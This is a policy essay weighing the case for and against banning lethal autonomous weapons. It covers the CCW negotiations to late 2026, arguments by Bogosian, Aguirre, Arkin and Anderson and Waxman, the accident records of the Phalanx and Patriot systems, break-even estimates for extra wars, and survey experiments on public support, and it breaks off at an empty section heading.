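# The case against banning lethal autonomous weapons, and whether a ban would matter for coordination and military stability

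## What autonomous weapons are and what a ban would forbid

An autonomous weapon is one that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. States have debated since 2014 whether to outlaw some or all of these weapons. Most of that debate has taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The UN Secretary-General, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots want binding rules, but the United States and Russia do not.

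Diplomats disagree about a ban, and so do people whose main worry is large-scale catastrophe, such as a war between great powers, a nuclear exchange, or the loss of control over advanced AI (AI able to do most intellectual work at or above human level). Some of them think a ban is unnecessary. They argue that letting machines choose targets does not determine whether great powers stay at peace or whether states can later cooperate over advanced AI. Defenders of a ban answer that autonomous weapons could start or widen wars by accident, and that the way states handle them now will shape the rules they write later. The disagreement depends largely on which weapons, and which ban, each side has in mind.

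### Definition by function

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it does, not on its shape or software.

The American MQ-9 Reaper is a large armed drone. Its crew sit at a ground station, watch a video feed, choose a target and fire the missile. Because people make every decision to attack, it is a remotely operated weapon, like most military drones.

The Phalanx gun on American warships is an autonomous weapon because it can fire without a person approving the shot. Its radar detects an incoming missile, its computer determines whether the missile is a threat, and the gun fires, all within seconds. A sailor switches the system on and can switch it off. Navies have relied on such systems for decades without much controversy.

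The third example is a small explosive drone that picks out a person and dives at them. The Turkish-built Kargu-2 is usually suggested as a real case. Turkey allegedly used it in 2020 to hunt down soldiers of the Libyan National Army. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a briefing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Creutz (2026) notes that neither states nor manufacturers seem willing to say whether such incidents involved full autonomy.

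Specialists often classify these cases by the person's place in the decision "loop". As Creutz explains the terms, a human in the loop must approve each use of lethal force, a human on the loop watches and can intervene, and a human out of the loop can do nothing once the system is running. The Reaper's crew are in the loop and the Phalanx operator is on it. The last two arrangements both fit the definition above, because the weapon doesn't need a person's approval to attack. The two differ in the degree of human control, meaning how far a person understands, decides on and can stop a particular use of force. According to an explainer on the Geneva talks by the Turkish outlet Anews, the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where.

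A weapon can be autonomous without AI. Creutz points out that a fixed sequence of programmed steps can also produce autonomy. Read literally, the definition covers even a landmine, because its pressure plate is a sensor and no one decides who steps on it. But plenty of military AI falls outside the definition. Israel's Lavender program marked suspected Hamas members for attack, though people still ordered the strikes. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover decision-support systems like this.

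Governments took a long time to agree even on a definition. As late as May 2026, Creutz wrote that no common one existed. That September, the 128 CCW parties agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

### Three classes of target

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, offers a useful way to classify these weapons in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020). He excludes cyberweapons, non-lethal weapons and AI that only assists human decisions, then sorts the rest by what they attack.

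Aguirre worries most about anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which attack people. His main example is the "slaughterbot", a tiny drone with a camera, a processor and an explosive charge, which a small group could release by the thousand. He thinks such weapons have high potential for abuse and little military value to major powers.

Another class attacks crewed vehicles and military installations. Aguirre considers these less troubling in themselves, because a tank or an airbase is far more likely than a person to be a lawful target, and because mass damage would fall on an adversary's forces. He adds that armies facing effective weapons of this kind may soon replace their crewed vehicles with uncrewed ones, which would leave no crewed vehicles to attack.

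The remaining class attacks other machines, including missiles, drones and eventually other autonomous weapons. Ship defences such as Phalanx are in this class, and Aguirre knew of nobody who wanted to prohibit them. But a very effective defence against ballistic missiles could upset the nuclear balance, which depends on each side's ability to retaliate.

The classes are not sharply separated. Aguirre concedes that an army might quickly switch small drones from one type of target to another, and that making a non-lethal system lethal could take little more than putting the same software on different hardware.

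### What the main proposals would prohibit

"Ban" can refer to several quite different treaties. A total ban would forbid every lethal autonomous weapon before its use becomes common. Creutz lists African, Latin American and Caribbean states and the Non-Aligned Movement as the leading supporters of full prohibition. Read literally, their position would outlaw the Phalanx gun as well as the slaughterbot. Hardly anyone defends that reading. Aguirre wrote in 2020 that no one was really calling for a ban that reached even purely defensive, non-lethal systems.

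Most diplomatic effort now goes into the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Creutz names Austria, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands among its leading backers and reports that China accepts it in principle. In the version Creutz describes, states would prohibit weapons that no one can use in compliance with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and would permit others under human control. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024), most supporters of a treaty would go further and prohibit both weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control and weapons that target people.

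The ICRC, which promotes and helps develop the laws of war, has its own two-tier proposal. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, published ahead of the November 2026 conference, it says it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons. It wants to prohibit unpredictable ones and those that target humans directly. For the rest, it would limit the types of target, the area, duration and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use them.

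| Proposal | Weapons that attack people | Weapons that attack crewed vehicles and installations | Weapons that attack other machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban | Prohibits | Prohibits | Prohibits on paper; few would insist on it for ship defences |
| Two-tier approach, legal test only | Prohibits those that cannot comply with the laws of war; regulates others | Same test | Same test |
| ICRC | Prohibits | Restricts; prohibits if unpredictable | Restricts; prohibits if unpredictable |
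| Aguirre | Prohibits the slaughterbot type first | Leaves to negotiation | Mostly permits when defensive |

A treaty based only on the legal test might allow a drone that distinguished soldiers from civilians as reliably as a trained infantryman does. The ICRC's proposal would prohibit that drone because it targets people. Evidence about accuracy therefore matters much more for a treaty based on the legal test than for the ICRC's proposal. Showing how many sailors a missile defence saves is not an argument against the ICRC's proposal, because the defence targets missiles rather than people.

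### Where the law stands

Autonomous weapons already fall under the general laws of war. As Anews sets out, a force using them must still distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. No treaty deals with them specifically. The CCW has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, and most campaigners have wanted to add one on autonomous weapons.

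Work towards an international agreement has moved slowly. In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left for later whether it would be legally binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

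Resolutions on autonomous weapons have broad support in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against one. Human Rights Watch drew attention to the abstainers, who included China, India, Israel, Iran, Türkiye and Ukraine, many of which invest heavily in military AI. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed another resolution in November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In October 2026 the number in favour rose to 163, according to the campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC reads that resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. However, Assembly resolutions are not binding, and a small island state's vote counts as much as that of a state that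 manufactures drones.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ran past its deadline into the early hours of 21 November. All 128 parties had to agree to any decision. Secretary-General António Guterres asked them for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Reuters reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*).

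The most detailed account of the last night is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), by Magnus Løvold of Lex International. Lex International advocates a treaty, so the account is partisan. According to Løvold, supporters began the week with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday they were discussing a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and they then gave up the word "protocol" in stages. At about two in the morning the text still referred to negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Yeni Şafak reported that the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed the dispute over the verb.

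The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to do so, and must then recommend what legal form the instrument should take. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reported. That is accurate, but the 2028 decision will also need consensus, so any one party can block it.

Russia says existing law is sufficient and emphasises the benefits of autonomous weapons. In Creutz's account, it resists both binding and non-binding regulation. It also insists on keeping the subject inside the CCW. The United States takes a less absolute position. It has sponsored a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, but it does not want binding limits while it competes with China. In 2025 it voted against a related UN resolution on military AI, objecting that the text could lead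 to a global governance regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In a Guardian report relayed by Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats said Russia had deliberately obstructed the Geneva talks, whereas the Americans had looked for a compromise. The same report listed China among the states willing to consider a protocol.

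Campaigners object mainly to the delay. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026) and its partners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate prohibitions on some weapons and regulation of others. Afterwards, Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate" and warned that postponing binding rules put civilians at risk. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

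### What armed forces field now

Automatic missile defences are established equipment, but drones that choose their own targets are much rarer, and the evidence about them is poor. Creutz judged in May 2026 that it was still unclear whether a fully autonomous weapon had ever killed anyone on a battlefield, but increasingly evident that human oversight was shrinking in some of the systems used in Russia's war against Ukraine. By November activists were saying that drones able to strike independently had been used in select instances but not widely deployed, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Development is ahead of confirmed use. China, for example, first flew the Jiutian, a large drone designed to release swarms of smaller ones, in December 2025. Outsiders have difficulty confirming autonomous strikes because a strike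 looks much the same on video whether or not a person approved it, and public information often does not show how much a human did.

### Strategic stability and crisis stability

Two terms from nuclear strategy recur throughout the dispute. Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little reason to strike first or to race for more arms. It depends mainly on second-strike forces, which are nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate, such as missiles on submarines that an enemy cannot find. If each side knows that the other could still retaliate, neither gains anything from a surprise attack. A technology that exposed the submarines or shot down the surviving missiles would make retaliation less certain.

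Crisis stability is a narrower idea, meaning the absence of pressure to attack first during a confrontation. Suppose two navies face each other in a disputed strait, each with drones that could cripple the other's fleet in minutes. Neither government wants a war. But if the side that shoots first would win the exchange, each has a reason to act on an uncertain warning and knows the other does too. Two countries with secure nuclear forces can still face this problem at sea. Inadvertent escalation means that a conflict starts or widens without any government intending it.

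Autonomous weapons could affect strategic stability and crisis stability in different ways. Missile defences and submarine-hunting drones can affect strategic stability, and the threat to a submarine is much the same whether software or an officer gives the final order to attack. The speed of machines and their unpredictability when they encounter each other mainly affect crisis stability.

### The sceptical argument

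The main written case against campaigning for a ban comes from Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit. In 2017, shortly after Elon Musk and more than 100 other experts asked the UN to act, Bogosian argued against joining the effort in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources. Bogosian disclosed having just begun work on a research proposal for the US Army, but said these views predated it. In a longer review in 2019, Bogosian concluded that the weapons were more likely to be good than bad, but with enough uncertainty that a person could reasonably stay neutral.

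The argument has four premises.

1. *Autonomous weapons do little net harm.* Machines would take the place of soldiers who might otherwise die. Cheaper wars might also be more frequent wars, but Bogosian found no clear case that total casualties would rise, and thought that campaigners needed one.
2. *They are not what decides stability.* Armies will hand decisions to machines only when the machines are competent enough, and by then they should be at least as good as people at avoiding errors. Machines do react faster, but a government that has lost only equipment can accept compensation and step back.
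3. *They are not what decides cooperation over AI.* Advanced AI would have so many uses, civilian and military, that restricting one or two of them would hardly slow the competition. In 2017, Bogosian added, universities and technology companies led the field and armed forces were adopting their methods.
4. *A ban would not hold.* Bogosian read the research on arms control as mixed at best, with agreements lasting only while the weapons in question are not vital to national security.

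The first three premises deny, in turn, that a ban would reduce deaths, lower the risk of war, or improve the prospects for agreement on AI. The fourth denies that a ban could deliver any benefit that depends on states complying with it. A defender of a ban therefore has to show that states would comply with some ban well enough, and that at least one of the benefits is real and large. Bogosian also argued that military AI is a good place to develop standards of safety and reliability, because weapons attract ethics panels and international scrutiny, and that a ban would give up that opportunity.

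Aguirre's 2020 essay is the main reply, although he wrote it before seeing Bogosian's posts. He argues that governing autonomous weapons would provide practice and a precedent for governing advanced AI, and that some anti-personnel types amount to weapons of mass destruction. He also argues that an arms race in autonomous weapons would raise the chance of a great-power war, whose expected harm far outweighs any soldiers' lives saved. He rejects the idea that the weapons are inevitable, pointing to earlier agreements on biological weapons and blinding lasers.

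Bogosian and Aguirre came closer on one point when they debated the essay in its comments. Bogosian observed that Aguirre, unlike some other advocates, wanted to prohibit only certain classes of weapon, and he was unsure whether so limited a ban would help or harm the development of safe AI. The limited ban also creates a difficulty for Aguirre, who says he worries most about accidental war between autonomous weapons that react to one another too fast for people to intervene. The weapons most likely to cause such a war are machines built to fight other machines, many of which he would permit or leave to negotiation, rather than the slaughterbots he would prohibit first. On this point, his case therefore depends less on the prohibition than on the rules about human control that he wants for the weapons he would not ban.

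## Whether replacing soldiers with machines would reduce deaths

Bogosian's first premise was that autonomous weapons do little net harm. This is true only if machines kill no more people than soldiers would in the same war, and if governments that no longer lose soldiers don't fight so many extra wars that the added deaths cancel out the lives saved. Roboticists and lawyers have argued about the first condition since before the Geneva talks began, mostly without battlefield data. The number of extra wars that would offset the lives saved is easier to estimate, because it depends mainly on what share of a war's dead are civilians.

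### Machines without fear or anger

The humanitarian case for autonomous weapons starts from the fact that frightened and angry people can behave badly. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research the US Army helped to fund, made this case in 2010 in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. The paper cites a 2006 survey by the US Surgeon General's Office of soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating non-combatants, by hitting or kicking someone or by damaging property unnecessarily. Some 17% agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

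Arkin gave six reasons why a machine might do better:

- It does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target.
- It can carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that sees through walls.
- Its designers can leave out fear and anger.
- It need not force new information to fit what it already expects. Arkin noted that this human error may have contributed to the American cruiser Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
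- It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
- Working alongside soldiers, it could record and report their misconduct, which might itself restrain them.

His laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation, and his list of unsolved problems included telling combatants from non-combatants. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he wrote that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, but "not soon and not easily". He called an outright ban premature, though he said he was not averse to one, and he supported a moratorium until the weapons met international standards.

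Arkin's evidence of misconduct by soldiers also comes largely from conditions he thought too hard for machines in the near term. Iraq was a counterinsurgency in which fighters hid among civilians, whereas he expected ethical machines to be useful first in wars between states and in narrow tasks. In a later exchange, he suggested clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas.

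Soldiers also kill civilians for reasons other than panic or rage. Arkin's own list of causes includes ethnic cleansing, punishment of a population and strategic usefulness. Replacing soldiers with machines that feel no anger would not protect civilians from a government that wants them dead.

### What a ban would give up

The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued against a treaty on the grounds that machines might prove more humane. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), they argued that weapons become autonomous gradually, as designers automate one function after another. During this process, machines may come to misidentify fewer targets, estimate harm to bystanders more accurately or do the same job with less explosive. A ban on development as well as use would stop anyone from finding out whether they can. The harm from such a ban would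 be hard to see, because nobody could identify the people whom a better weapon would have spared. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, they wrote that it would be morally wrong not to seek such gains.

Some critics argue that a human must make every decision to kill, however well a machine performs. Anderson and Waxman answer that the standard of behaviour matters more than whether a person or a machine meets it. *Robots and respect*, an article in moral philosophy, disputes this. It grants that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted, but holds that the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants does not rest only on consequences, and that autonomous targeting is wrong even in those settings. Someone who accepts this would oppose the weapons even if they saved lives.

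For people who care mainly about deaths, how much of a potential reduction a ban would give up depends on what it prohibits. Anderson and Waxman were criticizing a 2012 Human Rights Watch proposal to ban development as well as use. The ICRC's proposal would still allow weapons that attack other machines, within limits, and would not restrict decision-support systems.

Much of the hoped-for precision does not require autonomy. A remotely operated robot also has no life to protect, and it can carry the same sensors and use the same software to warn its operator that a child is in the room. Anderson and Waxman accept that target-recognition tools might prove suitable only for recommending targets to a person. Autonomy adds speed, the ability to keep working when an enemy jams the radio link, and freedom from the operator's carelessness or anger. That last benefit could be real, since Arkin cites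 cases in which investigators blamed drone crews for civilian deaths. But neither he nor Anderson and Waxman measure how many civilian lives an army would save or lose by removing the operator.

### Telling civilians from combatants

Critics say that no machine will ever be able to distinguish civilians from combatants as the laws of war require, or judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Anderson and Waxman reply that nobody can be so sure about the future of a young technology, but they acknowledge the difficulty. To judge proportionality, software would have to assign values to targets, buildings and categories of people, estimate the probability of harm to each, and compare the result with a standard of "excessive" for which lawyers have no formula. In 2013, Anderson and Waxman thought engineers were a long way from achieving this in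 places full of civilians.

They proposed avoiding the problem at first by giving the weapon a fixed rule, such as holding its fire or asking an operator whenever it detects a person within a set distance of the target. Armed forces could also confine such weapons to places with few civilians, such as the deep sea. Both measures would make autonomous weapons easier to use lawfully, but a weapon used only where there are few civilians cannot save many civilian lives.

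Computer vision has improved greatly since 2013, which weakens the claim that machines will never recognise what they see. But recognition isn't the whole task, because a man with a rifle may be a fighter, a policeman or a shopkeeper afraid of looters, and a camera may record the same picture in each case.

Bogosian argued in his 2019 review that no army will adopt a machine that cannot tell its own troops from the enemy's, and that a machine that can do so can also tell an enemy uniform from civilian clothes. This argument works best when both sides wear uniforms and fails against insurgents who dress as civilians. An army can also avoid hitting its own troops by giving them transponders or keeping them out of the area, in which case it does not need a machine that discriminates well.

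Anderson and Waxman expected some state to build and sell a weapon that attacked whoever was firing and took no account of bystanders. "Autonomous and unlawful is easy", they wrote, whereas a lawful weapon for a crowded city is hard to build. They wanted the United States to respond by promoting shared standards, and thought a treaty would do little to restrain the states most likely to make such weapons. Bogosian was more hopeful about careless armies, expecting controllable machines to replace undisciplined soldiers. That would reduce civilian deaths only where commanders wanted to reduce them and their troops were the obstacle.

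### Who answers for a wrongful killing

A soldier who murders a prisoner can stand trial. If a machine kills the prisoner, critics ask, whom would a court try?

Bogosian's answer in his 2017 post, *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, draws on his time in the artillery. An observer requests fire on a position, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates for civilians and friendly troops, and a gun crew carries out the order. No one person stops to consider whether the killing is moral. If the shells kill innocent people, the blame often falls on the commander whose procedures were at fault. Bogosian argued that if an autonomous weapon killed them, the blame would likewise fall on the engineer or programmer. In 2019 he added the commander who chose to use the weapon, the maintenance crew, the manufacturer and the officials who wrote the requirements.

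Arkin argues that a machine is not a moral agent, so a human must always bear responsibility for its use. Anderson and Waxman add that code leaves a record of its designers' choices, which investigators can examine more closely than a soldier's state of mind. They also think critics rely too heavily on criminal trials. In their view, the laws of war protect people mostly by holding a whole side responsible for how it plans operations and instructs its forces. They would not give up a real reduction in deaths to guarantee that someone can always be punished.

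These answers cover negligence well but are less convincing when nobody was negligent. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so if a well-tested weapon mistakes a wedding party for a convoy, the commander and the programmer may both be innocent of any crime. Bogosian would call that a tragic accident, like others in war. When many people might be at fault, each can also blame someone else.

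Weaker accountability could increase deaths by making armies more careless. Bogosian pointed out that courts seldom punish war crimes committed without autonomous weapons, so there may be little accountability to lose. But he conceded that operators sometimes leave too much to a machine whose limits they don't understand.

### The Phalanx estimate and the Patriot shootdowns

Bogosian used the example of the Phalanx gun to try to show with figures that an autonomous weapon can save more people than it kills by accident. By his count, the gun had killed two people in accidents. He estimated how many more sailors would have died if the US Navy had used manually operated guns instead.

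He looked at four American ships that carried the Phalanx and had suffered fatal incidents: a missile strike, a suicide bombing and two collisions. These killed 71 of the roughly 1,000 crew. He assumed that without their nine Phalanx guns, the ships would have needed 18 manual turrets and 36 extra sailors. At the same death rate, about 2.5 of those extra sailors would have died (36 × 71/1,000), slightly more than the two deaths that the Phalanx caused.

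Counting only ships that had fatal incidents is sound, because extra gunners on other ships would have survived and added nothing to the total. But the estimate is fragile. It assumes that the navy would have added 36 people to the crews rather than reassign sailors already on board, and the two death tolls it compares differ by only half a life. In 1996 a Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American attack aircraft during an exercise, and both crew members ejected safely. Had they died, the gun's toll would have been four and the comparison would have reversed. On the other hand, Bogosian left out any sailors saved when a faster gun stops a missile, and counting them would help his case.

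The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system that can also fire automatically, has a worse record than the Phalanx. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew, and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. Those three deaths occurred within 11 days, whereas Bogosian counts two for the Phalanx over decades. The Patriot system classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on its radar. Its operators had about a minute to decide and accepted the classification, so human involvement did not prevent the attack.

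Despite these three deaths, the Patriot may still save more lives than it takes. In 1991 a single Iraqi missile that a Patriot battery failed to intercept killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. Preventing one such strike would save more lives than both shootdowns took. But the shootdowns show that a weapon's accident rate in one setting is a poor guide to its rate in another. The Iraqi air force stayed on the ground in 2003, so almost every aircraft that the Patriot radars detected was friendly, and even a small error rate put friendly crews at risk.

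The same problem would be far worse for an anti-personnel autonomous weapon in a city. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 people in a district are fighters, and that the software correctly classifies 99% of both fighters and civilians. It will mark 99 fighters for attack, but also 99 of the 9,900 civilians, so half of the people it marks will be civilians. The Phalanx mostly faces missiles over open water, so its record is a poor guide to how such a weapon would perform.

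### How many extra wars would cancel the savings

Even if machines fight no worse than soldiers, they may make war more likely, because a government that expects none of its own soldiers to die has one less reason to avoid it. A simple calculation shows how strong this effect would have to be before total deaths rose.

Let *c* be the share of a war's deaths that are civilian. Suppose both sides replace all their soldiers with machines, and each war kills as many civilians as before. Each war then causes a fraction *c* of its former deaths, so total deaths rise only if the number of wars grows by a factor of more than 1/*c*. The number of wars must more than double if half of the dead are civilians, or grow by more than a third if three-quarters are.

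Armies are unlikely to automate completely. If machines remove only a share *a* of military deaths, each war causes 1 − *a*(1 − *c*) of its former deaths, and the break-even factor is

1 / (1 − *a*(1 − *c*)).

| Civilian share of deaths | A fifth of military deaths removed | Half removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.18 | 1.60 | 4.00 |
| 50% | 1.11 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 75% | 1.05 | 1.14 | 1.33 |
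| 90% | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.11 |

Under partial automation, a much smaller increase in the number of wars would therefore cancel the lives saved. If half of the dead are civilians and machines prevent half of soldiers' deaths, one-third more wars would be enough to cancel the benefit. The number of wars would have to double to do so under full automation.

Bogosian took 50% as his central figure for the civilian share of war deaths, from a 1989 study by William Eckhardt that covered several centuries of war. The share varies widely among recent wars. In Bogosian's survey of conflicts, it was about 0.3% in the Falklands in 1982, 25% in the Donbas, 40% in Bosnia, and 73% to 84% in Kosovo. Fully automating a war like the Falklands would prevent almost all the deaths, and such wars would have to become about 300 times as common before total deaths rose. Wars like Kosovo would have to become only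 19% to 37% more common.

These figures leave out people who die later from disease, hunger or ruined hospitals. By Bogosian's count, the 1991 Gulf War directly killed 105,000 to 125,000 soldiers and 8,500 to 26,000 civilians, a civilian share of at most about 20%. He accepted that indirect deaths could bring the civilian toll to several hundred thousand. If 300,000 civilians and 115,000 soldiers died, the civilian share rises to 72% and the break-even factor falls from at least 5 to about 1.4. Bogosian replied that anyone who counts indirect deaths from war must also count those from the alternatives, such as economic sanctions, which can ruin civilian lives while leaving soldiers unharmed. That is fair when war replaces sanctions, but it does not help when a government would otherwise have negotiated or done nothing.

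Replacing soldiers with machines could increase total deaths if it made governments go to war much more often. In 2017 Bogosian examined this possibility with a model from a paper he had written as an undergraduate. Assuming that civilians make up 50% of deaths, he found that total deaths would rise only if governments regarded the difference between losing people and losing equally capable machines as more than a third of the whole cost of war. He thought total deaths could rise or fall. He saw machines as more beneficial in wars of national security, where a government will fight whatever its losses, and less so in foreign interventions, where public dislike of casualties matters more.

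### One-sided wars

Foreign interventions also have the lowest break-even factor, as Bogosian's figures for the Iraq War show. He gives 4,800 coalition deaths, 35,000 Iraqi combatant deaths and 100,000 civilian deaths, or 139,800 in all. If the coalition had sent only machines and nothing else had changed, the total would have been 135,000. Since 139,800/135,000 is about 1.036, a 3.6% increase in wars of this kind, or one extra war for every 28, would cancel the reduction in deaths. Excluding Iraqi combatant deaths raises the figure to 4.8%, or one extra war for every 21.

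The extra deaths could also come from longer wars. The American-led campaign in Iraq lasted almost nine years. At the same average rate of killing, about four more months would have cancelled out the lives saved by replacing soldiers with machines. Longer wars may be the more likely cause because fear of casualties, as Bogosian observes, did not stop the invasions of Iraq and Afghanistan, though it made governments reluctant to continue the long campaigns that followed.

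He does not think longer campaigns are necessarily bad. He argues that such stability operations do good at least half the time, and that the American withdrawal from Iraq in 2011 contributed to the rise of Islamic State. If he is right, machines that made withdrawal less urgent might have saved lives overall. The dispute over one-sided wars therefore depends largely on whether foreign interventions help local people, which has little to do with autonomous weapons.

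In wars like Iraq, precision matters more than the safety of the intervening troops. If machines had also reduced civilian deaths in Iraq by 10%, they would have saved another 10,000 people, twice the number of coalition soldiers who died, and the break-even increase would have risen to about 12%. But coalition fire killed only a minority of the civilians who died, so machines would have had to cut the deaths the coalition caused by far more than 10%. The humanitarian case for using machines in such wars therefore depends mainly on Arkin's unproven claim about how they would behave.

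### Body armour and remote control

Bogosian, like Anderson and Waxman, argues that the worry about leaders going to war more readily when fewer lives are at risk would also count against other ways of protecting people. Bogosian notes that body armour and army medics also keep soldiers alive, and nobody wants to ban them to make politicians more cautious. Anderson and Waxman say that banning autonomous weapons for this reason would treat endangered people as hostages, because governments would deny soldiers or civilians available protection to put more pressure on leaders to avoid war. They add that the amount of war depends far more on politics, diplomacy and the nature of threats than on any one kind of weapon.

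Body armour could make governments more willing to go to war by protecting their soldiers, but this effect would have to be large to outweigh the lives saved. If armour prevented a fifth of military deaths in wars where half of the dead were civilians, the number of wars would have to rise by 11% to cancel the benefit. Few people believe that armour has influenced governments that much. Full automation could have a larger effect, because it would prevent nearly all casualties on the side that had it.

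Remotely operated weapons are a more difficult comparison for supporters of a ban, because a crew that flies an armed drone from another continent is as safe as the staff who launch an autonomous one. A treaty that prohibited autonomous weapons but allowed remotely operated ones would still let governments fight without risking their troops. Bogosian made this point in 2017, and it is hard to rebut for air strikes.

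This argument is weaker for war on the ground. Remote control needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and usually one or more operators for each machine. Anderson and Waxman expected that jamming would push armies towards weapons that need no link. Autonomy could therefore let machines replace infantry where remote control could not, which would increase the temptation to fight. A ban might slow that change, but it could not restore the risk to a country's own forces that drones have already removed.

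### Whether people support force more readily

If uncrewed weapons make wars more frequent, one likely reason is that voters object less. Several research groups have tested this with survey experiments, in which people read slightly different versions of a story and then say whether they approve of an attack.

Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, recruited more than 3,000 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read one of 12 mock news reports about a planned American attack in Yemen, and roughly 300 people read each report. The reports varied whether the attack involved drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and whether its purpose was to fight terrorists, restrain a hostile state, stop mass killings or protect a government from being overthrown. The drone reports stated that no American personnel would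 be at risk.

People supported drone strikes more than ground attacks, whatever the purpose. They also preferred drones to piloted aircraft, except when the purpose was humanitarian. The differences were small. As the risk to Americans rose, average support on a four-point scale fell slightly, from just below "somewhat approve" towards "somewhat disapprove". The difference in support between drones and ground troops was about as large as the difference between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones might change the majority view when the public is closely divided, but were unlikely to have much effect on how often wars occur.

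Even that small effect may come partly from the design of the experiment. Leaders may choose drones for missions that would be especially dangerous for troops, so participants who learn that an attack involves drones may picture a different conflict. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) reports three experiments that repeated the test but told people the weather had determined the choice of weapon. Support for drone strikes and for ground troops then did not differ. However, in a series of experiments in *Prone to Drone*, Shelby's dissertation at Purdue University, people saw drones as less risky than ground forces and supported military force more as a result.

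Voters mind civilian deaths as well as soldiers' deaths. *Civilian casualties and public support for military action* reports four experiments with representative samples in the United States and Britain. In all four, people supported military action less when it killed more foreign civilians, and the effect was moderate. An army of machines would therefore still face some public restraint, provided that people learned about the civilian deaths.

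Together, the experiments suggest that changes in public opinion are unlikely to double the number of wars, but they cannot rule out a 3.6% rise in one-sided interventions. No survey of this kind could detect so small a change in what governments do, and approving of a fictional attack is very different from a cabinet deciding to go to war.

These experiments also mostly concern remotely operated drones. Walsh and Schulzke point out that the pilots of such drones are already far from the battlefield, so autonomy cannot make them safer and should not raise support by lowering expected casualties further. It may even reduce support. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. In every country, respondents gave the lowest rating to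 a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Even so, the system's average rating fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

Opinion also depends on how well people expect the weapons to work. Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran an experiment on support for autonomous weapons in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support in similar ways in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. If machines came to identify legitimate targets as well as Arkin hopes, the public would probably object to them less, and governments would find it easier to use them.

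## How autonomous weapons could start or widen a war by accident

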